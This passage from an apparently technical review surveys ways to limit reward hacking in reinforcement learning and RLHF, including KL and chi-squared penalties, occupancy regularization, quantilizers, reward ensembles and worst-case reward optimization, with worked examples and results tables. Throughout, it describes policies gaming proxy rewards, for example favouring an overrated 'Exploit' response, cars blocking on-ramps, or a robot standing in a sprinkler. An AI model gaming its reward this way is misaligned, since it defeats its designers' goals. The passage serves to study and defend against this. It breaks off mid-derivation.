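With a penalty, the distance depends on the scale of the reward model's scores. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. In the example, a developer who sets β = 0.5 and then switches to a reward model with scores twice as large gets the policy from the β = 0.25 row. The KL divergence rises from 0.51 to 6.47 nats and the true reward falls from 0.37 to −1.92. A hard limit of 0.51 nats would have given the same policy under both reward models. A developer knows the radius in advance only with a hard limit, but can approximate one by adjusting β during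 training to keep the divergence near a target.

Neither method is safe at every setting. In the example, a policy that always gives Exploit is 9.21 nats from the reference, so a limit of 9.21 nats or more has no effect. The limit may also apply to the average over prompts, as the penalty does. A limit of 0.1 nats on the average over 100 prompts permits 10 nats on one prompt if the policy leaves the rest unchanged, and an optimizer will move furthest on the prompts where it can gain the most proxy reward. A separate limit for each prompt prevents this. All these versions measure distance from a fixed reference, whereas limits on distance from the current policy start again at every update.

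### Chi-squared divergence and correlated rewards

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts from the idea that designers have some ordinary range of behavior in mind and pick a score that tracks their goal over that range. The paper therefore calls a reward function a correlated proxy if its correlation κ with the true reward is positive on the reference policy's behavior. The two rewards can still differ by any amount on behavior that the reference policy rarely or never shows. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

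The correlation leads to a bound in a few steps. Let $\tilde x$ and $x$ be the proxy and true rewards after subtracting each one's mean under the reference policy and dividing by its standard deviation there, $\sigma_{\hat r}$ or $\sigma_u$. The part of the proxy that the true reward does not explain is $e=\tilde x-\kappa x$. Under the reference policy it has mean zero and variance $1+\kappa^2-2\kappa^2=1-\kappa^2$. Write $\mu_\pi$ and $\mu_{\text{ref}}$ for the distributions of behavior under the new policy and the reference. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

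$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[e]=\sum\big(\sqrt{\mu_{\text{ref}}}\,e\big)\,\frac{\mu_\pi-\mu_{\text{ref}}}{\sqrt{\mu_{\text{ref}}}}\;\le\;\sqrt{(1-\kappa^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_\pi\|\mu_{\text{ref}})}.$$

Substituting $e=\tilde x-\kappa x$ and rearranging gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[x]\;\ge\;\frac1\kappa\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[\tilde x]-\sqrt{(1-\kappa^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_\pi\|\mu_{\text{ref}})}\Big).$$

The left side is the improvement in true reward over the reference policy, in standard deviations. The bound holds if the new policy only takes actions that have nonzero probability under the reference. Maximizing the right side means maximizing the proxy reward minus $\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}$, with $\lambda=\sigma_{\hat r}\sqrt{1-\kappa^2}$, so a better proxy needs a smaller penalty.

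In the four-response example, κ is 0.98. For the β = 1/3 policy, the bound allows the true reward to fall by up to 0.214 from the reference, and the actual drop is 0.213. For the policy that gives Good with probability 0.996, the bound guarantees a gain of at least 0.73, and the actual gain is 0.90. The bound thus distinguishes two policies with the same KL divergence, using no information about which responses are bad beyond the correlation and the standard deviations.

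A worse proxy doesn't guarantee a larger gain, despite the factor $1/\kappa$. Laidlaw and colleagues show that the guaranteed gain is at most $\frac{1-\sqrt{1-\kappa^2}}{\kappa}\sqrt{\chi^2}$ standard deviations, which is $0.82\sqrt{\chi^2}$ at κ = 0.98 and $0.27\sqrt{\chi^2}$ at κ = 0.5.

Sometimes the bound does not guarantee any gain. For every κ between 0 and 1, the paper constructs cases in which some policy improves both rewards but the right side of the bound is never positive. In these cases, much of the proxy's variation comes from the starting state, which no policy can change. The safest choice under the bound is then to keep the reference policy, which avoids reward hacking but gains nothing.

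The bound also requires an estimate of κ from true rewards. If the sample contains no Exploit, the estimated correlation is one and the recommended penalty is zero, so a developer who takes the estimate at face value will have no protection. The KL bound has the same weakness. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider the guarantee weak for another reason and plan for the worst reward function with the given correlation.

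### Why occupancy matters

For a policy that acts over many steps, $\mu_\pi$ is its occupancy measure, which records how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there, with later steps discounted by a factor γ per step:

$$\mu_\pi(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbf 1\{s_t=s,\,a_t=a\}\Big].$$

The policy's average reward is the expected reward under this distribution. The KL penalty in RLHF instead compares the policy's action probabilities with the reference's in each state the policy reaches. Small differences in those probabilities can add up over time.

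One of the paper's constructions shows how a small change in actions can cause a much larger change in the states an agent visits. The agent nearly always starts in a good state, and at each step it has a small chance of moving permanently to a bad one. If that chance is 1% under the reference policy and γ = 0.99, the agent spends about half of its discounted time in the bad state. A new policy that doubles the chance to 2% raises that share to about two thirds, even though the two policies' action distributions in the good state differ by only 0.004 nats. As γ approaches one and the chances of leaving the good state shrink in proportion to 1 − γ, the difference in actions goes to zero, but the share of time in the bad state still rises from a half to two thirds.

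Laidlaw and colleagues use this construction to prove that no f-divergence penalty on action distributions can guarantee an improvement in true reward, however the divergence is scaled. For any such penalty, some environment has a policy that raises the penalized objective and lowers the true reward.

The distinction makes no difference for a chatbot that answers one prompt with one response, because no later states depend on the answer. For KL divergence, it also makes no difference if one treats each token as a separate action, because only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text. It matters once a model holds long conversations or uses tools, because a user's reply or a tool's output can lead to different states after the same action. Laidlaw and colleagues expected language-model training to move toward such settings.

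### ORPO and its results

Nobody can compute an occupancy measure in closed form for a realistic environment. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore train a second network, a discriminator, to tell the new policy's states and actions from those of the reference. Its output $\hat d(s,a)$ estimates the log of the ratio between the two occupancy measures. The method, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), alternates between updating the discriminator and training the policy with PPO on an adjusted reward,

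$$\hat r(s,a)-\frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{\widehat{\chi^2}}}\,e^{\hat d(s,a)},$$

where $\widehat{\chi^2}$ is the current estimate of the divergence. The deduction grows in proportion to the occupancy ratio, so behavior that the policy shows 100 times as often as the reference costs 100 times as much as behavior it shows equally often.

They tested the method in five environments, each with its own reference policy:

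- In a traffic simulator, the proxy is average speed and the true reward is total commute time with its sign reversed. Without a penalty, autonomous cars learn to block highway on-ramps, so that traffic already on the highway moves freely while the cars behind them never get anywhere.
- A pandemic simulator has a policy that sets lockdown levels, and the proxy omits the political cost of some decisions.
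- A simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes has a policy that gives insulin. The true reward is health, while the proxy puts weight on saving money on insulin.
- In the RLHF experiment, a large reward model acts as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy.
- In a small grid world, a robot waters tomatoes. The proxy also pays it for standing in a sprinkler, from which all the tomatoes look watered.

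In every environment, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the reference policy, but training on the proxy without a penalty gave a lower true reward than the reference policy did. The table gives the median true reward over five random seeds, using the best penalty strength for each method. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Environment | Reference | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
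|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not run |
| Grid world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The glucose result is the clearest support for the theory. A KL penalty on actions prevented the collapse but never beat the reference policy, while the occupancy penalty recovered about 86% of the gap between the reference and a policy trained on the true reward. In the pandemic simulator the same penalty recovered only about 11%, and the best variant, a KL penalty on the states alone, recovered 21%.

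The evidence for preferring chi-squared to KL is weaker than the evidence for preferring occupancy to actions. In RLHF, the chi-squared and KL results differ by 0.13, less than the KL penalty's standard deviation of 0.27 across seeds. The chi-squared results varied much less, with a standard deviation of 0.07. The "true" reward in this experiment is the large reward model, which is itself a proxy. Laidlaw and colleagues did not train a policy on it because they found that enough optimization could hack it too.

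The comparison also uses the true reward to choose the best penalty strength, and a real developer would not have the true reward. The paper partly addresses this by showing that the occupancy and chi-squared penalties did well over a wider range of strengths than the KL penalty on actions.

### Sampling from the top of the reference

The remaining method limits how much more likely any response can become, instead of penalizing distance from the reference. A quantilizer ranks the reference policy's responses by proxy reward, keeps the highest-ranked responses that together have probability $q$, and samples from them in their original proportions. Each response it keeps becomes $1/q$ times as likely as under the reference policy. Jessica Taylor proposed the method while working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI safety, and MIRI's *New paper*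 (2015) summarizes her results.

The guarantee follows directly. Let $c(y)\ge0$ be any cost that the proxy reward leaves out. No response's probability grows by more than a factor of $1/q$, so

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[c]\;\le\;\frac1q\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[c].$$

A quantilizer's expected cost is at most 10 times the reference policy's at $q=0.1$, and at most 100 times at $q=0.01$. The bound holds however heavy the tail of the error is, as long as the average error is finite.

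Taylor also proved that no method with an equally good guarantee can get more proxy reward. Suppose a policy makes some response 50 times as likely as the reference does. An adversary who can distribute a fixed expected cost over the reference policy's responses would put all of it on that response, making the policy's expected cost 50 times the reference's. The guarantee therefore depends only on the largest such ratio. Given a cap on that ratio, a policy gets the most proxy reward by raising the highest-scoring responses to the cap and dropping the rest, as a quantilizer does.

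If $k$ is the expected hidden cost under the reference policy, a quantilizer's true reward is at least its proxy reward minus $k/q$. In the four-response example, $k$ is 0.0006 and this lower bound is highest when $q$ is about 0.1. The same $q$ is best for any $k$ between 0.0002 and 0.1, because the proxy reward drops sharply where Good ends and Plain begins. A developer who overestimated $k$ a hundredfold would therefore still choose the right $q$.

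Such a developer wouldn't need to have seen an exploit. Suppose annotators carefully check 1,000 reference responses and find none that the reward model overrates. They can then be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of responses are overrated. If no response can be overrated by more than six points, $k$ is below 0.018, and the quantilizer at $q=0.1$ has a guaranteed true reward of 0.82. But if a response could be overrated by 1,000 points, $k$ could be as high as 3 on the same evidence, and the guarantee would fall to −29. The quantilizer's bound on the damage from rare mistakes grows in proportion to how bad they can be, and sampling the reference policy gives little evidence about that.

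Ryan Carey's *When to Use Quantilization* examines which assumptions about the hidden part of the reward justify quantilization. If the proxy misses only losses, quantilization has the best guarantee. If the hidden losses have a known limit but the hidden gains do not, a developer might as well pick the response with the highest proxy reward. If both can be arbitrarily large and the developer knows only their average under the reference policy, large gains on some responses may be offsetting large losses on others, so only exact imitation of the reference has any guarantee. Carey thinks the last case fits fully general autonomous tasks, where actions can have distant effects, and considers it an open question whether important tasks satisfy Taylor's assumption.

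*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applies the same idea to an agent in an environment where the observed reward is false in some states. The agent visits every state, lists those whose observed reward exceeds a threshold, picks one at random and stays there. If corrupt states can have the maximum observed reward, an agent that chose the state with the highest observed reward would probably end up in a corrupt one. The random choice picks a corrupt state with probability at most the number of corrupt states divided by the length of the list, and the average regret is close to zero when few states are corrupt.

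Quantilization's guarantee weakens over long sequences of decisions, and MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If a policy quantilizes ten successive choices at $q=0.1$, a particular sequence of ten can become $10^{10}$ times as likely. If a harm arises only from the whole sequence, the guarantee is then too weak to be useful. A language model that quantilized each token instead of each response would have the same problem. *Quantilal Control for Finite MDPs* extends the method to sequential decisions by adding a penalty term to the reward, and gives an algorithm that finds the resulting policy in polynomial time.

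### Equal KL, different policies

The table compares three policies for the four-response example. All are about 2.3 nats from the reference, whose true reward is 0.10. The chi-squared policy uses the penalty strength given by the correlation bound.

| Policy | KL (nats) | Chi-squared | Largest ratio to the reference | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential tilt, β = 1/3 | 2.27 | 477 | 2,179 | 1.19 | −0.11 |
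| Chi-squared penalty | 2.32 | 10 | 117 | 1.02 | 0.95 |
| Quantilizer, $q=0.1$ | 2.30 | 9 | 10 | 1.00 | 0.996 |

The difference comes from how each measure treats the ratio $w(y)=\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$. KL divergence is the new policy's average of $\log w$, chi-squared is its average of $w$, minus one, and a quantilizer caps the largest $w$. The harm from an overrated response is its reference probability times its error times $w$, so harm grows in proportion to $w$, while KL per unit of the new policy's probability grows only with $\log w$. The tilt makes Exploit 2,179 times as likely, and the quantilizer makes it 10 times as likely. The tilt therefore does 218 times as much harm through Exploit but adds only 3.3 times as much KL per unit of the new policy's probability.

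Exploit, which has the highest proxy reward, accounts for 1.67 of the tilt's 2.27 nats of KL divergence from the reference. Nearly all of the quantilizer's 2.30 nats come from Good, whose probability rises from 0.1 to 0.999.

A developer could limit the tilt's increase in the weight of rare responses just as tightly by raising β to about 1.3, which keeps every ratio below 10. But the true reward would then be only 0.19, because a β that limits the increase for a three-point response to tenfold only about doubles the weight of a one-point response. The quantilizer increases both by the same factor.

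Caps on the ratio protect less against a common error. If Exploit made up 5% of the reference policy's responses instead of 0.01%, with the difference taken from Plain, the quantilizer at $q=0.1$ would give it half the time and earn −1.0, compared with −0.05 for the reference. A developer would have a good chance of noticing this flaw before training, because the proxy and the true reward would have a correlation of −0.65 under the reference policy and annotators would see an Exploit in one response in twenty.

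The strongest argument for bounding the policy concerns errors too rare to show up in testing. Errors that are common under the reference tend to be caught in ordinary testing, and the rarer ones can do much harm only if the policy makes them far more common or if each one is extremely severe. A cap on the ratio of the policy's probabilities to the reference's deals with the first possibility but not the second, since a response that the reference gives once in a million attempts can still be disastrous at one in a hundred thousand.

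## The case for planning against the worst plausible reward

A limit on how far a policy may move restricts all unfamiliar responses alike, including those that the reward model scores correctly. A designer can instead leave the policy free to move and put the ambiguity set on the reward function. The set $\mathcal R$ then holds every reward function that the evidence still allows, and the policy maximizes the lowest reward that any of them would give it:

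$$\max_\pi\;\min_{R\in\mathcal R}\;\mathbb{E}_\pi[R].$$

As with a ball of distributions, the set should contain the true reward but few absurd ones.

### Subtracting the uncertainty

The simplest version scores each response by its estimated reward minus the uncertainty about that estimate. It comes from offline reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm learns a policy from a fixed dataset and cannot try an action to see what happens. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, credit the rule to 2021 work by Jin, Yang and Wang.

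Suppose the designer has a margin $\Gamma(y)$ for each response such that $|\hat r(y)-u(y)|\le\Gamma(y)$. The plausible rewards are then all the functions within these margins, and the lowest of them is $\hat r-\Gamma$. Let $\hat\pi$ be the policy that maximizes the average of $\hat r-\Gamma$, and let $\pi'$ be any other policy. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[u]-\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[u]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[\hat r+\Gamma]-\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\hat r-\Gamma]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[\hat r+\Gamma]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[\hat r-\Gamma]\;=\;2\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[\Gamma].$$

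The margins give the first inequality, and the second holds because $\hat\pi$ maximizes $\hat r-\Gamma$. Relative to $\pi'$, the pessimistic policy therefore loses at most twice the average uncertainty about the responses of $\pi'$. If the data cover one good policy well, the loss relative to that policy is small, even if other responses are very uncertain. If $\hat\pi$ maximized $\hat r$ alone, the same argument would bound the loss by $\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[\Gamma]+\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\Gamma]$. The second term is the average uncertainty about the responses of the optimized policy, which may be very large.

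In the four-response example, 1,000 labeled reference responses would include about 900 Plain, 100 Good and probably no Exploit. Suppose the margins are 0.03 for Plain, 0.1 for Good and 6 for Exploit, which is large because nobody has checked an Exploit response. The pessimistic scores are then −0.03, 0.9 and −3, so the policy always gives Good. The bound allows a loss of up to 0.2 relative to the best policy, but the actual loss is zero. If the margin for Exploit were below 2.1, the policy would always give Exploit and earn −3. The guarantee requires margins that cover the true error, even for responses that nobody has labeled.

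### Disagreement among reward models

A developer can get margins from an ensemble of reward models trained on the same comparisons from different random starts. Coste and colleagues tried three ways of combining the models' scores: taking the average, taking the lowest, or subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) show in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* that one formula covers all three.

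They replace the single score of a response with a distribution $p$ over its possible rewards. An imagined adversary may swap $p$ for a worse distribution $q$, at a price of β per nat of KL divergence. The effective reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

$$\tilde r\;=\;\min_q\;\Big\{\mathbb{E}_q[r]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\Big\}\;=\;-\beta\log\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

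This is the KL calculation behind distributionally robust training, with the rewards of one response in place of a dataset's losses and a penalty weighted by β in place of a radius. As β grows, the penalty keeps the adversary close to $p$ and $\tilde r$ approaches the average reward, while as β approaches zero, $\tilde r$ approaches the lowest reward. If $p$ is normal with mean μ and variance σ², then $\tilde r=\mu-\sigma^2/(2\beta)$, which is the variance rule with its multiplier fixed at $1/(2\beta)$.

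Substitute the formula into the exponential tilt, and the robust rule multiplies a response's reference probability by the harmonic mean of the factors $e^{r_i/\beta}$, where $e^{r_i/\beta}$ is the factor that model $i$ would give alone. Averaging the scores gives the geometric mean of these factors instead. Hahami and colleagues also derive a Bayesian version, in which uncertainty raises the effective reward, and it gives the arithmetic mean.

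Suppose eight of ten models give Exploit a score of 3 and two give it −3, while all ten give Good a score of 1. At β = 1, the factor for Good is 2.7 under every rule. For Exploit, it is 16 under the arithmetic mean, 6 under the geometric mean and 0.25 under the harmonic mean. Only the harmonic mean, which is the robust rule, makes Exploit less likely than it was under the reference policy.

The variance shortcut can be inaccurate when the scores are split like this. At β = 0.5, the exact effective reward of Exploit is −2.2, but the shortcut gives −4.6, lower than any of the ten scores. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the shortcut for small ensembles because other features of the distribution are harder to estimate than the variance. With five models, even the variance estimate has a relative error of about 71%.

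The paper offers theory but no experiments. For simplicity, it ties the coefficient β to the KL penalty on the policy, which leaves developers one less setting to tune. The two may not need to match, however, because the KL penalty concerns distance from the reference policy, while β concerns trust in the reward models.

An ensemble also protects only against errors on which its members differ. If each of five models had an independent 20% chance of recognizing Exploit, there would be a 33% chance that none did, in which case the effective reward would be 3 at every β. Real models learn from the same comparisons, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. Hahami and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Eisenstein and colleagues that ensemble members can share failures. They add that ordinary preference labels make calibration worse, because a 51% preference and a 99% preference produce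 the same label.

### Unfamiliarity as a penalty

Yu and colleagues get an uncertainty estimate from a single reward model. They apply it to best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes $N$ responses to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. This involves no training, but a larger $N$ still optimizes more strongly against the reward model, since a response can become up to $N$ times as likely. With $N=512$, a response that the model writes once in 10,000 attempts appears among the candidates for about one prompt in twenty.

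Their method, caution, trains a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal representation of typical responses. The network copies poorly when a response is unlike those it trained on. Its squared error becomes the penalty:

$$\hat r(x,y)-\lambda\,\big\|P(x,y)-T(x,y)\big\|^2,$$

where $T$ is the representation and $P$ the network's copy. Earlier reinforcement learning research used the same kind of error as a bonus for exploring unfamiliar states. Training the network takes prompts and the language model's own responses, but no human labels.

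Yu and colleagues tested caution on responses from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, using the correctness of the final answer as the true reward. They trained the copying network only on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. MATH-500 has harder mathematics, and BigBench-Hard also covers other subjects. Each cell gives the percent accuracy at the best $N$, then at $N=512$.

| Problems | Reward model only | Reward model and penalty | Penalty only |
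|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3, 71.5 | 82.6, 81.1 | 81.3, 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5, 8.5 | 12.3, 10.1 | 13.6, 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3, 1.7 | 18.5, 11.0 | 22.9, 22.1 |

On GSM8K, the penalty removes most of the decline in accuracy at large $N$. The paper's headline gains of 4.2% and 15.5% are relative, and both use the best result with the penalty. That result is 3.3 percentage points above the reward model's best result and 11.1 points above its result at $N=512$. When both methods use $N=512$, accuracy is 9.6 points higher with the penalty. The paper also describes accuracy as rising monotonically with $N$, but in its table, accuracy with the penalty is 1.5 points below its peak at $N=512$.

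On GSM8K, results were best with 60% to 80% of the weight on the penalty. On the two unfamiliar sets of problems, selection worked better without the reward model. The right weight for the penalty therefore depends on how reliable the reward model is on new prompts, which the developer does not know.

The penalty measures how unfamiliar an answer is, not whether it is wrong. A long, wrong answer to a question about laundry ranked first of 1,000 under the reward model and 996th with the penalty. Yu and colleagues think the penalty was probably high because the answer ignored the required format, so an exploit in the usual format might have escaped a high penalty. Copying the representation more accurately did not improve the penalty. A full-size network had about half the copying error of a lightweight one, but accuracy at $N=512$ was 80.2%, compared with 82.2% for the lightweight network.

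Yu and colleagues prove, for a linear reward and under assumptions they describe as somewhat strong, that the cautious method's advantage over ordinary best-of-N grows at least as fast as $\sqrt{\log N}$, up to a constant. The offline guarantee requires the penalty to be an upper bound on the reward model's error, but nothing in the method ensures this.

### Every reward that correlates with the proxy

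Margins and ensembles let the adversary pick the worst reward for each response separately, so it can give every response whose reward is uncertain a very low reward at once. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu and colleagues constrain the reward function as a whole. They start from the assumption behind ORPO, the occupancy penalty of Laidlaw and colleagues, that the proxy and true rewards have a correlation κ under the reference policy. Their uncertainty set contains every reward function with that correlation to the proxy and a fixed mean and variance under the reference policy.

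The worst member has an exact formula. As in ORPO's bound, let $\tilde x$ be the proxy reward standardized under the reference policy, and $x$ a candidate true reward on the same scale. Every candidate has the form

$$x=\kappa\,\tilde x+\sqrt{1-\kappa^2}\;v,$$

where $v$ has mean zero, variance one and no correlation with $\tilde x$. The designer knows the $\tilde x$ part, and the adversary chooses $v$. Let $w=\mu_\pi/\mu_{\text{ref}}$ be the ratio of the new policy's occupancy to the reference's, and $m$ the new policy's average of $\tilde x$. Because $v$ averages zero and is uncorrelated with $\tilde x$, subtracting $1+m\tilde x$ from $w$ changes nothing in the new policy's average of $v$:

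$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[v]=\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\text{ref}}}[w\,v]=\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\text{ref}}}\big[(w-1-m\tilde x)\,v\big]\;\ge\;-\sqrt{\chi^2-m^2}.$$

The last step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and $\chi^2$ is the divergence of $\mu_\pi$ from $\mu_{\text{ref}}$. The adversary reaches the bound with the reward

$$x^*=\kappa\,\tilde x-\sqrt{1-\kappa^2}\;\frac{w-1-m\tilde x}{\sqrt{\chi^2-m^2}},$$

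so the policy's objective becomes

$$\max_\pi\;\;\kappa\,m-\sqrt{1-\kappa^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-m^2}.$$

The worst plausible reward is low for behavior that the policy has made more common than the behavior's proxy reward accounts for. A policy whose ratio $w$ rises linearly with the proxy reward gets no penalty, whereas ORPO penalizes the whole of $\chi^2$. Since Liu and colleagues compute the exact minimum over the set of plausible rewards, their lower bound on the true reward is never below ORPO's.

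In the four-response example, the reference policy gives only three kinds of response, so $v$ has two possible forms. One is the true reward, and the other assigns Exploit about +8.9 and leaves Plain and Good almost unchanged. The best policy against both makes Good 10 times and Exploit 30 times as likely as under the reference policy, in proportion to their proxy rewards of 1 and 3. It gives Good 99.7% of the time and earns a true reward of 0.988, compared with 0.95 for the chi-squared penalty. The same policy is optimal for any κ below about 0.998. With more kinds of response, the set of possible $v$ is infinite, and κ matters more.

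The set does not restrict the reward of Unseen. A response with reference probability zero does not affect the mean, variance or correlation, so the adversary can make its reward arbitrarily low. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their constraints "become vacuous" wherever the reference policy never goes. In theory, this keeps the policy within the reference's support, because the worst-case reward has no lower bound if the policy ever leaves it, but the algorithm estimates $w$ with a discriminator network, which may miss such visits.

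They compared their max-min method with ORPO in the five environments used by Laidlaw and colleagues. They also ran a version of ORPO whose discriminator was trained for much longer. In the table, worst-case returns are in standard deviations from the reference policy's average, and true rewards are in their original units, with glucose in thousands. Higher is better for both.

| Environment | Worst case, ORPO | Worst case, ORPO with longer training | Worst case, max-min | True reward, reference | True reward, ORPO | True reward, max-min |
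|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −19,600 | −13,500 | −268 | −1,004 | −666 | −750 |
| Pandemic | −5,310,000 | −4,460,000 | −63 | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 |
| Glucose | −27.5 | −8.8 | −1.7 | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 |
| Grid world | −1.51 | −1.09 | −1.37 | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 |
| RLHF | −1.84 | not run | −0.10 | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 |

Max-min training has the best worst-case reward in four environments, often by a very large factor. Some advantage is expected, since this is the quantity it optimizes. ORPO does better on the true reward in traffic, the grid world and RLHF, though it has the advantage of being tuned on that reward. In RLHF, an ensemble of five reward models with averaged scores reached 16.12, below both methods.

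A worst case of minus five million standard deviations requires a reward function that nobody would seriously propose, so whether the worst case is below zero matters more than how far. Every reward function in the set averages zero under the reference policy, which means a policy that copied the reference would have a worst-case return of zero. All five max-min policies have worst-case returns below zero. They raised the true reward in every environment, but the method's bound would not have guaranteed any improvement.

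The worst-case figures also leave out visits to states and actions that the reference policy never reached. In the grid world, the max-min policy made such visits about a third as often as ORPO with longer training, but its return elsewhere was lower. It does better overall only if the reward for an unseen action can be more than about 13,500 standard deviations below average. In the pandemic and glucose environments, the discriminator found no unseen behavior, but Liu and colleagues suspect it may have missed rare cases.

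They also tried restricting the set to weighted sums of features the designer names, with no negative weights. In traffic, the features are speed, acceleration and the gap between vehicles. Against this smaller set, the worst case was +0.20 in traffic and +0.65 in the pandemic simulator, so the bound did guarantee an improvement. But when they evaluated the same policies with the features of the true reward, such as commute time and political cost, the worst cases were −0.12 and −0.17. The guarantee held only if the designer had listed the right features.

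### Choosing the correlation

In theory, setting κ too low is safe, because a lower κ makes the objective more pessimistic, so the policy may gain less but cannot end up below the reference. But when Liu and colleagues trained at nine values of κ from 0.1 to 0.9, the max-min policy beat the reference on true reward only at 0.3 and 0.4 in the traffic simulator, and only at 0.7 and above in the pandemic and glucose simulators, so no tested value worked in all three. At κ = 0.1 the traffic policy scored −1,428, compared with −1,004 for the reference. Extra pessimism alone should not cause this, which suggests that estimation or training failed.

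One way to choose κ is to pick the value whose policy has the best worst-case return. This doesn't require true rewards, but it tends to favor trusting the proxy. Raising κ shrinks the set of plausible rewards, so a policy with a positive average proxy reward always looks safer at a higher κ. Liu and colleagues say there is no principled way to choose κ when it is unknown. They suggest minimizing the largest regret over all values of κ, but have not tested this.

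They also suggest obtaining true rewards for a sample of the reference policy's behavior and using the lower end of a confidence interval for κ. With 200 samples and an observed correlation of 0.5, the standard 95% interval runs from 0.39 to 0.60. That interval assumes roughly normal data, and a few rare, large errors can make it badly wrong. In the example, a sample of 200 responses would contain no Exploit 98% of the time, and in those cases the penalty would vanish, as ORPO's does.

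### Stopping when the angle no longer guarantees a gain

A correlation between two reward functions weights each behavior by how often the reference policy shows it. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) instead compares the two functions over everything a policy could do. In an environment with finitely many states and actions, each policy's occupancy measure is a point, and the points for all policies form a solid with flat faces. A policy's expected reward is the dot product of its point with the reward function, so a reward function acts as a direction. The paper measures the angle between two rewards after removing the directions in which no policy can move. The angle is zero exactly when both rewards rank all policies in the same order.

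If the designer knows that the angle between the proxy and true reward is at most θ, the geometry gives a rule for when to stop optimizing. When the optimizer's current step makes an angle φ with the proxy direction, its angle with the true reward is at most φ + θ, so the true reward must rise as long as that sum is below 90°. At first the policy can move straight in the proxy direction, so φ is zero. When it reaches a face of the solid, it has to turn and follow the face, and φ grows. With θ = 30°, the designer would stop once φ reached 60°, because beyond that angle the step could lower some true reward within the allowed range.

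Karwowski and colleagues use this picture to explain why true reward rises and then falls. They derive an early stopping method that provably avoids the fall, and they bound its regret. They also derive a training method that maximizes the worst-case reward when the true reward is uncertain.

They looked for this fall in true reward in small environments, including grid worlds, random transition tables and trees, with proxies at a range of angles from the true reward. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward was lower at full optimization than at some earlier point. In the rest, stopping early could not have increased the true reward and might have reduced it. A designer who knows only an upper limit on the angle cannot tell these cases apart.

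An angle is also much harder to know than a correlation. In the four-response example, the two rewards have a correlation of 0.98 under the reference policy, which is the cosine of about 11°. With all four responses weighted equally, the angle is about 165°. A limit of 165° would forbid any optimization. With a limit of 11°, and only Plain, Good and Exploit available, the rule would never trigger, and steepest ascent on the proxy would continue until the policy gave only Exploit.

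For a language model, the unweighted angle would count every possible string equally. Nearly all of these strings are gibberish that no policy would produce, so a large angle might not matter. A small angle would rule out serious exploits, including responses that the reference policy never gives. But no sample of the reference policy's responses can establish that the angle is small, because the angle depends on the true reward of responses outside the sample.

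## The case for small steps and repeated re-estimation

The limits discussed so far are all measured relative to the reference policy, and the developer has to set them from evidence about that policy's responses. That evidence will rarely include an exploit as uncommon as the one in the four-response example, but optimization makes the exploit more common. The policy at β = 0.5 gives Exploit 2.4% of the time, so 100 of its responses have a 91% chance of containing at least one. Its true reward is still well above the reference policy's, so a developer who paused there to collect new judgments would probably find the flaw before it did serious harm.

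This is the argument for replacing one large radius with many small ones, each centered on the current policy, and measuring again before every step. But most of the theory behind it assumes that the reward is known, so it guards against errors other than a wrong reward.

### Moving part of the way

An algorithm that improves a policy in steps starts by estimating advantages. The advantage $A_\pi(s,a)$ is the extra reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following policy π, compared with following π throughout. Switching to the highest-advantage action in every state can make the policy worse, as Kakade and Langford (2002) explain in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*. If the estimated value of a state can be wrong by up to $e$, the standard guarantee allows the new policy to be worse than the old one by up to $2\gamma e/(1-\gamma)$, where γ is the discount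 factor, which is $198e$ at γ = 0.99.

Their alternative, conservative policy iteration, mixes a small share α of the proposed policy $\pi'$ into the old one:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}=(1-\alpha)\,\pi_{\text{old}}+\alpha\,\pi'.$$

Let $\mathbb A$ be the average advantage of the actions $\pi'$ would take, over the states that the old policy visits, and let $\bar A_{\max}$ be the largest absolute value of that average in any single state. Kakade and Langford prove that the gain in reward is at least

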